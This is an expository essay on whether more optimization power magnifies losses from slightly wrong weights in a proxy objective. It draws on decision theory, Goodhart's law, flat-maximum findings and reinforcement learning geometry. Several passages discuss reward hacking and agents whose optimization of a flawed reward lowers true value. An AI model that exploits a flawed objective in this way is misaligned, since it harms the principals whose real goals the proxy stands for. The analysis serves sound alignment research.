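# Whether greater optimization power amplifies the cost of small weight errors

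## Weight errors, optimization power and ways of measuring the cost

An objective can include all the right things and still get their relative importance slightly wrong. For example, a town council that values its residents' health and income equally might hire a planner to divide a budget between the two, but mistakenly write instructions that weigh health at 0.6 and income at 0.4. The planner would spend too much on health and too little on income, though few residents would notice if the budget were modest. Writers on decision theory and AI safety disagree about how much harm such an error would do if the agent were far more capable, with some expecting ruin and others expecting a loss about as small as the error.

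The *true value* of an outcome is how good it really is, by the lights of whoever sets the goal (economists call this party the principal; here it is the council). The *proxy* is the function that the agent actually maximizes in place of the true value. Both depend on *features*, the measurable aspects of an outcome that count towards its value, such as health or income. If an outcome x has features x₁ to xₙ, then in the simplest model

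V(x) = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

U(x) = ŵ₁f₁(x₁) + ŵ₂f₂(x₂) + … + ŵₙfₙ(xₙ)

where V is the true value, U is the proxy, and each function fᵢ turns an amount of a feature into an amount of good. The proxy has the right features and the right functions but the wrong weights. A *weight error* is the difference ŵᵢ − wᵢ, which for the planner comes to +0.1 on health and −0.1 on income. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, since doubling all of them leaves every comparison between outcomes as it was, so it does no harm to let them add up to one.

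Proxies can go wrong in other ways. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, focuses on proxies that omit features, such as step count as a proxy for health, and distinguishes them from proxies that include every feature but use too simple a formula. For example, an evaluator who has no idea what α and β are might use x + y when the true value is αx + βy. The council made the reverse error, giving unequal weights in its instructions when the true weights are equal. Formally, omitting a feature is also a weight error, because the proxy gives that feature a weight of zero. But the error is small only if the feature hardly mattered, and much of the alarming mathematics about proxies concerns omission.

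### Two meanings of optimization power

An agent with more *optimization power* may have more outcomes to choose from, or it may choose better among the same ones. Money, tools and authority enlarge the agent's *reachable set*, which is all the outcomes it can bring about. Skill and computing time let it search its existing set more thoroughly.

The planner example shows how differently these can behave. Suppose that one unit of budget buys one unit of health or of income, and that the value of each good grows as the square root of its amount, so each further unit adds less. With 100 units, the best plan is an even split, worth 7.07. A planner who cannot search and picks a split at random gets 6.67 on average. A planner who searches perfectly but uses the faulty weights puts about 69 units into health and 31 into income and gets 6.93, about 2 percent short of the best. Better search therefore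 reduces the shortfall from 0.40 to 0.14, even though the weights are wrong. If the planner who searches perfectly has 10,000 units instead, the shortfall rises tenfold, to 1.37.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define power purely as search. Their agent faces a set of states of the world that stays the same however powerful the agent is. Each state x has an initial probability p(x), and a number k measures the agent's power. In their main illustration, the Boltzmann optimizer, the probability of ending up in state x is proportional to p(x) · e^(k·U(x)), where U(x) is the state's score. At k = 0 the initial probabilities are unchanged. As k rises, probability shifts from low-scoring states to high-scoring ones, and in the limit all of it is on the states with the top score.

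An older and much-discussed measure doesn't separate the two meanings. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, divides the number of possible outcomes by the number the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. This makes it hard to use the measure to study the cost of errors, because a rich planner and a clever one can both score many bits. Bits also don't measure how good the result is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find may be only slightly better.

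Better search can raise or lower true value, depending on how good the proxy's top-ranked outcome is. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studied the design of genetic circuits, where a fast simulator ranks the candidates and slower, more demanding models supply the reference score. In one controlled comparison, Flynn took the designs that a search had picked by simulator score and graded them against two references, on a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst. The first reference was the burden a circuit places on the cell's growth. The simulator's top-ranked design did poorly on it (0.771), and the shortfall of the search's picks rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search intensified. The second reference was the separation between the circuit's on and off signals. The top-ranked design was also the best on this measure, and the shortfall fell from 0.313 to 0.199. The simulator leaves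 growth burden out altogether rather than giving it the wrong weight, but search moves the agent towards the proxy's top-ranked outcome in either case.

An argument about searching a fixed set of outcomes more thoroughly need not hold for enlarging the set, or vice versa. Searching a fixed set can do no worse than the worst outcome in it, so any proof that thorough search ends in disaster must assume that the set contained a disastrous outcome from the start. Once the agent has found the outcome the proxy ranks highest, further search changes nothing. Enlarging the set can change which outcome ranks highest, how good the best outcome is and how bad the worst is, so a limit on the damage in a fixed set does not guarantee a limit as the set grows.

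### Regret, relative regret and loss against the start

*Regret* is the true value of the best reachable outcome minus the true value of the outcome chosen. *Relative regret* is regret as a share of the best reachable true value. One can also ignore the best outcome and compare the result with how things stood before the agent acted. This loss against the starting point is negative when the principal ends up better off. Let the town start with 100 units, half in each good, worth 7.07, and let the planner's budget grow:

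| Budget | Best reachable value | Value obtained | Regret | Relative regret | Loss against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.07 | 6.93 | 0.14 | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 1.37 | 1.9% | −62.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 707 | 693 | 13.7 | 1.9% | −686 |

Regret grows a hundredfold down the table. Relative regret stays constant because, with square roots, a hundredfold budget multiplies the worth of every split by ten; with other functions fᵢ, it can rise or fall. The council loses a little if the planner only rearranges what the town already had, but gains enormously if the planner brings new resources. In this example, then, greater power amplifies the cost of the weight error if that cost is measured by regret, but not if it is measured by relative regret.

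Relative regret depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Adding a constant to the true value changes the percentage but not the regret itself, so "2 percent short" is meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Utility scales in decision theory usually have no natural zero. Neth notes that a utility function u is normally unique only up to a transformation au + b, where a is positive. Flynn instead divides regret by the gap between the best and worst designs. This measure doesn't need a zero, but it can make trivial differences look large. In one of Flynn's cases, the normalized regret was 0.870, close to the worst possible, while the absolute gap was 0.085 decades (a decade is a factor of ten).

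The loss measured against the starting point depends on where the agent starts. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and an outcome is reachable only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best reachable outcome has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only x, which is a large weight error, drives y to zero and ends at a true value of about 4.25. The regret is 2.4 wherever the agent began. But the principal gains 0.25 if both features began at 2, and loses 1.75 if both began at 3.

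Many disputes about amplification depend on which of these measures the writer uses. Cross and colleagues use regret. They call a proxy catastrophic to a level η if, for any optimizer and any initial probabilities, the expected true value falls to η or lower as search power grows without limit. This guarantees a regret of at least the best value minus η. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) follows a definition by Skalse and colleagues under which reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed objective, occurs only when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward. By that definition, a planner who gets a value of 69.3 from 10,000 units when 70.7 was possible has incurred regret without reward hacking.

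### Goodhart's law and the two opposed claims

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, build on an earlier list by Garrabrant of four mechanisms behind the law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the score. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur in unusual outcomes where the proxy no longer tracks the true value. In causal Goodhart, intervening on a system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the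 proxy. Only the regressional and extremal kinds matter for weight errors, because a planner with two wrong weights in its instructions faces no opponent and has not mistaken a symptom for a cause.

Goodhart's law concerns whether a measure remains a good guide, not how much anyone loses by following it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "benign Goodhart" for cases where optimizing the proxy stays useful even under strong pressure.

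The claim that power magnifies small errors is usually discussed as "fragility", a usage Cross and colleagues trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. The idea is that if one modifies an accurate description of human values and optimizes the world for the modified version, the result will not be valuable by the original standard. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar argument formally, measuring loss roughly against the starting point. Their baseline is the best value a policy can achieve when whoever picks it knows nothing about the environment or the goal. They think of it as the value of the designer's situation before any AI arrives. They prove, under stated conditions, that an agent with full knowledge of its environment falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than that baseline, unless its proxy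 contains a very large amount of information about the true objective. They also prove that a suitably restrained agent can beat the baseline with a proxy that contains very little.

It is doubtful how far this applies to weight errors, because the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version relaxes this assumption only within clusters of outcomes, but a proxy with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives information about the value of every outcome.

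The opposing claim is that losses stay proportionate to the error. *Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that putting a minus sign in front of a value function is essentially a one-bit change and produces the worst possible optimized outcome, but also that small changes usually have small effects. These observations conflict only if "small" means the same thing in both. A minus sign is a short edit, but it moves every weight from w to −w. In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, the humans and the agent agree exactly on three of four switch settings. The fourth causes a collision, which the humans value at 0 and the agent at 1, so the disagreement is limited to one outcome but is as large as it could be there.

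The same group's informal summary, *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, comes closer to the council's case. It describes a restaurant agent that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but whose best plan can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The result sets no limit on how far the agent's rate of exchange between the two can be from the right one. The group concedes that a proxy close to the true value on every outcome would rule out the worst cases, but doubts that anyone could guarantee this in practice.

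Weight errors are small when every ŵᵢ is within some small ε of wᵢ. If power magnifies small errors, no fixed ε above zero keeps the loss tolerable once the agent is powerful enough. If losses stay proportionate to the errors, they remain within some fixed multiple of ε however powerful the agent becomes. The planner's table is already evidence against proportionate losses as measured by plain regret, which rises from 0.14 to 13.7 with the same two wrong numbers. The harder questions are whether relative regret can also rise, and whether a principal whose agent has only slightly wrong weights can end up worse off than before the agent acted.

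## Why small weight errors cost little near a balanced optimum

The council's planner gave health a weight of 0.6 when it deserved 0.5, an error of a fifth, yet the town lost only 2 percent of the value it could have had. The loss is much smaller than the error because the true value is nearly flat around its best point. At the even split, a unit of budget does as much good in health as in income, so moving one unit across loses almost nothing. The next unit loses slightly more. The twentieth loses about forty times as much as the first, but the planner stops there because that split is the best one under its faulty weights.

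### The second-order loss

Start from the split that is truly best, and let t be the number of units the planner then moves from income to health. If the true value V is smooth, then for small moves

V(t) ≈ V(0) + V′(0)·t − ½c·t²

where V′(0) is the slope at the best split and c is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope steepens as one moves away. If both goods get some of the budget, the planner could move either way from the best split, so the slope there must be zero. (If it weren't, a small move one way or the other would improve on the best.) Only the last term is left, and regret is about ½c·t².

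The weight error determines t. It makes each unit moved to health look better than it is by some amount e. The true slope after t units is −c·t, so the planner stops where the false gain and the true loss cancel, at t = e/c. Putting this into the formula for regret gives

regret ≈ ½c·(e/c)² = e²/(2c)

With 100 units and square-root values, c is 0.00071 and e is 0.0141. The formula gives a move of 20 units and a regret of 0.141, while the exact figures are 19.2 units and 0.137.

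Since e is proportional to the weight error, regret grows with the square of the error. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give the council a regret of 0.035, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.137, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.506. Each doubling of the error roughly quadruples the regret. An error a tenth the size of the council's, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, loses 0.02 percent of the best value. For small errors, this regret is much lower than it would be if it grew in proportion to the error.

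A given weight error causes more regret when the value function is flatter. Weaker curvature reduces the loss from a move of a given size, but it also does less to limit how far the planner moves. If the curvature halves, a move of a given size loses half as much value, but the planner goes twice as far. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the regret doubles. With more than two features, c becomes a matrix of second derivatives, and among errors of a given size, those that push the agent in the direction of weakest curvature cause the most regret.

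### A logarithmic budget

One case has an exact solution. Let the true value be the weighted sum of logarithms

V(x) = w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ

with weights that add up to one and a fixed budget B to divide among the goods. An agent that maximizes the proxy spends until the last unit does equally well everywhere by the proxy's lights, which means that ŵᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every good. The amounts must add up to B, so xᵢ = ŵᵢB. Each good gets its proxy weight as its share of the budget.

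The true value of that plan is log B + Σ wᵢ log ŵᵢ, and the best plan is worth log B + Σ wᵢ log wᵢ. Subtracting one from the other removes the budget and leaves

regret = Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/ŵᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and proxy weights, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and proxy weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204, using natural logarithms.

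The loss of 0.0204 is equivalent to losing 1 − e^(−0.0204), or about 2 percent, of the budget. With the faulty weights and 100 units, the council does as well as it would with the right weights and about 98 units. The loss cannot be stated as a percentage of the best value, because a logarithmic scale has no meaningful zero.

For small errors the divergence is close to ½ Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ, so it again follows the square law. Because of the division by wᵢ, an error of a given size does more harm on a feature with a small true weight. If health has a true weight of 0.1 and the proxy gives it 0.01, the error is 0.09, slightly less than the council's, but it costs 13.5 percent of the budget. An equal error in the other direction, with a proxy weight of 0.19, costs 3 percent. Whether an error is small therefore depends partly on the feature's true weight, and an error of about 0.1 can leave a minor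 feature badly underfunded.

The budget equivalent also allows a comparison between value functions with different curvature. In each row below, the true weights are equal and the planner uses 0.6 and 0.4:

| Worth of x units of a good | Planner's split | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 55 / 45 | 1.0% |
| log x | 60 / 40 | 2.0% |
| √x | 69 / 31 | 3.8% |
| x^0.8 | 88 / 12 | 6.9% |

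Returns diminish more slowly further down the table, so the same error shifts the planner's choice further and causes a larger loss. In the last row, the square law predicts a 10 percent loss. The actual loss is smaller because the planner has little income left to take away, and by that point the optimum is no longer meaningfully balanced.

### Curvature in the constraint

Small weight errors can cause little loss even when the value function is linear. Let the true value be V = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose the agent can reach any point in a ball of radius R centered at the origin. The best point lies on the surface in the direction of the true weight vector w, but the agent goes to the surface in the direction of the proxy weight vector ŵ. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the agent gets cos θ of the best value, so relative regret is 1 − cos θ, which is close to θ²/2 for small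 angles in radians. Relative regret is 0.4 percent at 5 degrees, 1.5 percent at 10 degrees and 6 percent at 20 degrees.

The planner's square-root problem is the same problem in other units. Let y₁ and y₂ be the square roots of the amounts spent on health and income. The value is linear in y₁ and y₂, and a budget of 100 becomes y₁² + y₂² = 100, a circle of radius 10. The angle between the weight vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) is 11.3 degrees, which gives the same 1.9 percent loss as before. Whether the curvature appears in the goal or in the constraint therefore depends partly on the choice of variables.

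Levitin and Polyak showed in 1966 that a curved constraint helps even when the objective is linear, according to *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (2017). That paper extends the result to learning, where an agent chooses repeatedly and "regret" means its total shortfall against the best fixed choice. *Fast Rates in Stochastic Online Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a bound on regret after T rounds that ranges from the order of log T for strongly curved sets to √T for sets without curvature. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 14 and 1,000.

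A penalty can also supply the curvature. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they commonly reward it for responses that a learned reward model scores highly and penalize it for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses, so a larger η means a lighter penalty. Training on a slightly wrong reward then gives a regret of about η/2 times the variance of the reward error, which is the same law with 1/η as the curvature. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with this penalty, bringing the loss down to a small enough L takes on the order of η/L samples, whereas earlier analyses needed on the order of 1/L². For a target of 0.01, that means 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring η and other constants. The loss in these results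 counts the penalty as part of the true goal, so a developer who cares only about the reward gets no such guarantee.

This argument requires curvature somewhere. Without it, a small weight error either changes nothing or makes the agent jump to a different corner of the reachable set. However, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* that regret averaged over a smooth distribution of such problems is again quadratic in the error.

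### The flat maximum

Psychologists and decision analysts found the same flatness in practical work. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote that the field had "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that expected payoff changes very little near the best decision. They were interested in experiments that pay subjects for accurate answers. In one, a subject says which of two lights is brighter, and should name the first whenever its probability of being brighter exceeds ½. If a right answer pays 1, a wrong one pays nothing, and all probabilities are equally likely, a subject who uses a cutoff of p earns ½ + p(1 − p) on average, which is (p − ½)² below the maximum. Even cutoffs of ¼ or ¾ reduce average earnings by only about 8 percent. They concluded that the experimenter's payoffs determine what subjects should do but barely penalize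 them for not doing it.

Others saw the insensitivity as a convenience. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that if competing models perform about equally well, one may as well choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

The best-known evidence concerns prediction. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear formulas with random weights predicted better than human judges. Dawes (1979) collected five such comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one, the task was to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their psychology graduate students, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the later ratings. Random weights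 with the right signs averaged 0.39 over 10,000 draws, and equal weights gave 0.48. The best possible weights, fitted afterwards to the same students, gave 0.54. Equal weights fell further short of optimal weights in another comparison, which used eleven personality scores to tell neurotic from psychotic patients. There equal weights gave 0.34 and optimal weights 0.46.

A result that Wilks proved in 1938 explains much of why small weight errors matter little. When an evaluator adds up many positively correlated variables, the totals from any two sets of positive weights have an average correlation that differs from one by an amount of the order of 1/k, where k is the number of variables. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) compared equal weights with weights set by rank, which run from k for the most important of k features down to 1 for the least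 important. Even when the features were uncorrelated, the two totals shared at least 79 percent of their variance for any number of features from two to ten. Dawes concluded that the skill lies in picking the right variables, and that simply adding them is then enough.

These findings provide weaker support for tolerating weight errors than they seem to. All the formulas used relevant variables with the right signs. More importantly, the researchers measured how well a formula ranks everyone in a pool, whereas an optimizer selects only the top-scoring options.

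### What remains after the dominated options are gone

An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights ranks a dominated option below the one that dominates it, so the choice of weights doesn't affect these comparisons. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, pointed out that these are the easy ones. An admissions committee needs no formula to prefer an applicant with high test scores and high grades to one with low scores and low grades. It has difficulty with applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other. Once the dominated options are gone, an option that is better than another on one feature must be worse on some other feature, so features that were positively correlated across the whole pool become negatively correlated among the remaining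 options.

McClelland estimated that in typical problems of this kind, the correlation between two features lies between −0.7 and −1. With k features, the average correlation cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1) if all pairs are equally correlated, and it tends to be close to that minimum. Negative correlation makes rankings much more sensitive to weight errors. Suppose the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the evaluator uses equal weights. The two rankings share 80 percent of their variance if the features are uncorrelated, but only 12 percent if the remaining options lie along a quarter circle, where the correlation is about −0.93.

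More thorough search therefore makes the choice more sensitive to the weights. If a planner compares three random plans, one will usually be better all round, and the planner will still choose it with slightly wrong weights. After an exhaustive search, only trade-offs remain, so the choice depends on the weights. This limits the equal-weights findings, especially for capable agents.

Weights that rank the options badly can still lose little value. McClelland separates ranking all the options from choosing one, and the same quarter circle shows why. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights choose (0.71, 0.71) over the best option, (0.95, 0.32), and still get 90 percent of the best value. The ranking is almost worthless, but the choice is fairly good because options near the best one are nearly as good. Reversing the weights loses 40 percent. Both figures follow from the cosine rule,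 since this frontier is part of a ball. The council's planner was choosing from a frontier of the same shape, so roughly correct weights are enough there. If a feature's true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95 percent of the value.

Real sets of options are less evenly spaced. Newman used the Automobile Club of Southern California's scores for 24 cars on eleven features, including conflicting ones such as fuel economy and acceleration, and found that the best car depended on the weighting scheme. By McClelland's account, the car ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points on the club's own scale, 13 percent below the 68 points of the club's choice. Weighting the features by rank led to the same car the club chose. Edwards, who had helped describe the flat maximum, also later recommended rank weights. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision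 Making*, by Stillwell and Edwards, presents them as a way of avoiding "the pitfalls of equal weights".

Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from a decision by the Denver police about which ammunition to buy. The police wanted bullets that reliably stop an attacker, while critics wanted bullets that cause less serious injury. Nobody could agree on the weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The city adopted the bullet this selected, which was better on both counts than the one in use, and Dawes counts this as a success for simple weighting. But Dawes also notes that only eight bullets were undominated, so any weighting would have chosen one of them. McClelland found that only three of the 80 candidates could ever come first under a linear formula. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and for avoiding injury, the three score (1, 0), (0.28, 0.86) and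 (0, 1). If the right weight for stopping power is 0.7, equal weights pick the middle bullet and get 65 percent of the best value. The council's error, using 0.6 when the right weight is 0.5, would lose 12 percent of the best value here, about six times the loss on a smooth circle.

Dawes and McClelland can both be right about Denver because there are two standards for judging the choice of bullet. One compares the chosen bullet with the old one, and the other measures regret, which is how far the choice falls short of the best available bullet.

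For smooth frontiers, McClelland describes the severity of the trade-off with a single number, a, where the options satisfy x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1. At a = 8 the frontier bulges so far outwards that one option scores 0.92 on both features, and at a = 1 it is a straight line. If the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and the evaluator uses equal weights, the loss is 0.3 percent at a = 8, 1.9 percent at a = 2 and 11.3 percent at a = 1.1. For other true weights, equal weighting at a = 1.1 can lose as much as 46.7 percent. McClelland found that on a frontier this straight, getting the weights in the right order matters most, and an evaluator who gives all the weight to the more important feature will lose less than 10 percent.

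## What happens when the best solution lies at a corner

McClelland's losses were largest on the frontier that was almost straight. If the frontier is exactly straight and the value function is linear, the planner has no reason to stay near a balanced split. Suppose the true weights are 0.55 for each unit of health and 0.45 for each unit of income, however many units the town already has. Each unit moved from income to health then gains 0.10, so the best plan spends all 100 units on health and is worth 55. An optimum like this, at an extreme point of the reachable set, is a *corner solution*.

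The same happens in any reachable set with flat sides, such as a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a polytope. Along a straight line, a linear function rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. From any point that isn't a corner, the agent can therefore keep moving without doing worse until it reaches one. At least one corner is always among the best outcomes, and unless there is a tie, it is the only one.

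### Thresholds and jumps

With true weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the planner's result depends on the proxy as follows:

| Proxy weights (health / income) | Plan | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | all health | 55 | none |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | all health | 55 | none |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | all income | 45 | 18% |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | all income | 45 | 18% |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | all income | 45 | 18% |

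The plan doesn't change until the weight on health drops below 0.5, and then the whole budget moves at once. An error of 0.04 on each weight causes no loss, while an error of 0.06 causes an 18 percent loss. Larger errors don't increase the loss, because the planner has already chosen the wrong corner.

*Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) gives the general form of the threshold, which it calls the "distance to degeneracy." This is the distance from a set of weights to the nearest set at which two corners tie for best. If the error is smaller than this distance, the agent makes the same decision as it would with the right weights, so there is no extra loss. A smooth frontier has no such threshold, because every error moves the plan a little.

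The plan can jump to another corner with little loss. If the true weights are equal, as they were for the council originally, a linear planner with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 spends nothing on income. The town loses nothing, because every split is worth the same. A small error can move the planner to another corner only if the two corners were nearly tied. An error of 0.01 on each weight causes the largest loss, 3.9 percent, when the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49. This is about 200 times the loss from the same error with square-root values, but it is still small. An error of 0.001 can cause a loss of at most 0.4 percent.

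Averaging over many problems makes the loss smaller still. Suppose many towns each have 100 units and linear values. Their true weights on health are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every planner overstates health by 0.05. Only the one town in twenty with a true weight between 0.45 and 0.5 gets the wrong plan. Those towns lose 5 units on average, so the average loss across all towns is 0.25 units, or a third of a percent of the best value. Halving the error halves both the share of towns affected and the loss in each, so the average loss grows with the square of the error. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues checked their general version of this result by simulation on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, and found that average regret grew as the error to the power of 1.98 to 2.02.

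In their formula, an error matters only to the extent that it pushes the weights across a boundary between corners, and it matters more when the corners are far apart. They applied this to a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours, using Californian prices. By concentrating a fixed number of price simulations where errors would change the battery's schedule, they reduced regret by 30.8 percent compared with spreading the simulations evenly.

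These averages are reassuring for someone who faces many separate problems, but less so for a principal who hands one large decision to one agent. That principal's risk depends on how clearly the best corner beats the others in that decision. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020) shows that how quickly regret shrinks as the estimated weights improve depends on how often the best corner wins by only a small margin. If it always wins by at least some fixed margin, sufficiently accurate weights lead to no regret.

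### Two bounds that need no curvature

A simple inequality limits the loss whether or not anything is curved. Let x* be the best reachable outcome and x̂ the one the agent chooses. Regret is

V(x*) − V(x̂) = Σ wᵢ · (fᵢ(x*) − fᵢ(x̂))

The agent chose x̂ because it scores at least as high as x* on the proxy, so

Σ ŵᵢ · (fᵢ(x̂) − fᵢ(x*)) ≥ 0

Adding this non-negative amount to the right-hand side of the first line gives

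regret ≤ Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ) · (fᵢ(x̂) − fᵢ(x*))

Regret is therefore at most the sum over features of the weight error times the difference in that feature between the chosen and the best outcome. The proof assumes only that the proxy has the right features and that the agent maximizes the proxy.

For the planner with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the bound is 0.10 × 100 for health plus 0.10 × 100 for income, or 20, while the actual regret is 10. The bound is tighter just past the threshold. With weights of 0.499 and 0.501, it is 10.2 and the regret is still 10. On a smooth frontier, the difference in features shrinks with the weight error, so the bound, which is the product of the two, shrinks with the square of the error. On a straight frontier, the difference can be as wide as the reachable set, so the bound is only proportional to the error and loosens as the set grows.

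The inequality also suggests bringing the corners closer together as a precaution. If the council requires at least 20 units for each good, the planner with the wrong weights spends 80 on income and 20 on health. This plan is worth 47, while the best plan the rule allows is worth 53. The regret relative to the best allowed plan therefore falls from 10 to 6, and the town gets 47 instead of 45. However, a planner with the right weights now gets 53 instead of 55.

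A companion bound doesn't mention features or weights at all. Suppose that the proxy and the true value differ by at most e on every reachable outcome. Then

V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − e ≥ U(x*) − e ≥ V(x*) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent maximizes U. Regret is therefore at most 2e. The agent can lose the full 2e if the proxy underrates the best outcome and overrates another. For example, if two options are worth 10 and 8, a proxy that is off by 1 on each may score both at 9, and the agent may choose the worse one.

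This bound holds at any level of power, whether power means the size of the reachable set or the quality of the search. Enlarging the reachable set doesn't loosen the bound, provided that the new outcomes also have an error of at most e. An agent whose search falls short of the top proxy score by s has a regret of at most 2e + s, so better search tightens the bound by reducing s. Searching harder may still lead the agent to a worse outcome, but when s is zero, that outcome is at most 2e worse than the best one available.

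*Robust Successor Features* (2026) contains the step that connects the two bounds. If the environment is the same, the error on any outcome is at most the length of the weight-error vector times the largest possible length of the feature vector. Small weight errors therefore guarantee a small e as long as the features are bounded.

The argument extends to agents that act over many steps. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) consider agents that learn under one set of weights and then act under another, as when an animal's weights on food and water change with hunger and thirst. They prove that the distance between the two weight vectors limits the loss from reusing the old behavior. To see why, suppose the two reward functions differ by at most r at each step and the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ. The total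 error on any course of action is then at most r/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2r/(1 − γ). This is 20r for γ = 0.9 and 200r for γ = 0.99. A more far-sighted agent can lose more in total, but the total it can earn grows by the same factor, so the limit on relative regret need not change.

These inequalities are the strongest formal support for the view that the damage from small errors stays bounded. They hold for every optimizer that maximizes the proxy, and nobody disputes them. But they assume that the proxy is close to the true value on every reachable outcome, including those nobody has yet seen, and Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when a proxy is accurate only on average, worst-case regret also depends on how well the data cover the outcomes the agent might choose.

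### Policies as points in a polytope

Corner solutions arise in simple budgets and also in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to earn as much numerical reward as possible. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used this geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to explain why training on a flawed reward often helps at first and then does harm.

Their environments are Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each state s and action a, let η(s,a) be the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is then

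J = Σ η(s,a) · R(s,a)

where R(s,a) is the reward. This is a linear objective, with the discounted counts as features and the rewards as weights. Errors in the rewards are therefore weight errors, however complicated the environment is.

The achievable sets of counts form a polytope. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. An environment with two states and two actions has four such policies, while one with 512 states and four actions, among the largest in the study, has up to 4⁵¹², or more than 10³⁰⁸.

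Karwowski and colleagues measure the error in a proxy by the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors, after removing any part of the rewards that does not affect how policies compare. At zero degrees the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180 degrees their rankings are opposite.

Training can be modeled as a path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Most training methods probably approximate such a path. In the interior of the polytope, the path runs parallel to the proxy vector, and the true return rises too if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a flat side, it turns and runs along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After this turn, and after each later turn at a new side, the true return may keep rising or start to fall.

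In a two-dimensional example, the planner starts with nothing spent and uses proxy weights of 0.45 for health and 0.55 for income. Spending rises in that ratio until the budget runs out at 45 units of health and 55 of income, where the true value is 49.5. The planner then moves spending from health to income until everything goes to income, and the true value falls to 45. This is still much better than spending nothing, but the planner would have done better to stop when the budget ran out.

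Whether the true value falls depends on two angles and on the direction of the error. In this example, the true and proxy vectors are 11.4 degrees apart, and the proxy is 5.7 degrees from the perpendicular to the budget line. The true value can fall along a side only if the angle between the vectors is the larger of the two. With proxy weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the angles are 4.6 and 1.1 degrees, but the proxy is on the same side of the perpendicular as the true vector, so the path turns towards health and the true value climbs to 55. The true vector is 5.7 degrees from the perpendicular, so the path ends at the other corner if the error turns the proxy further than that towards income.

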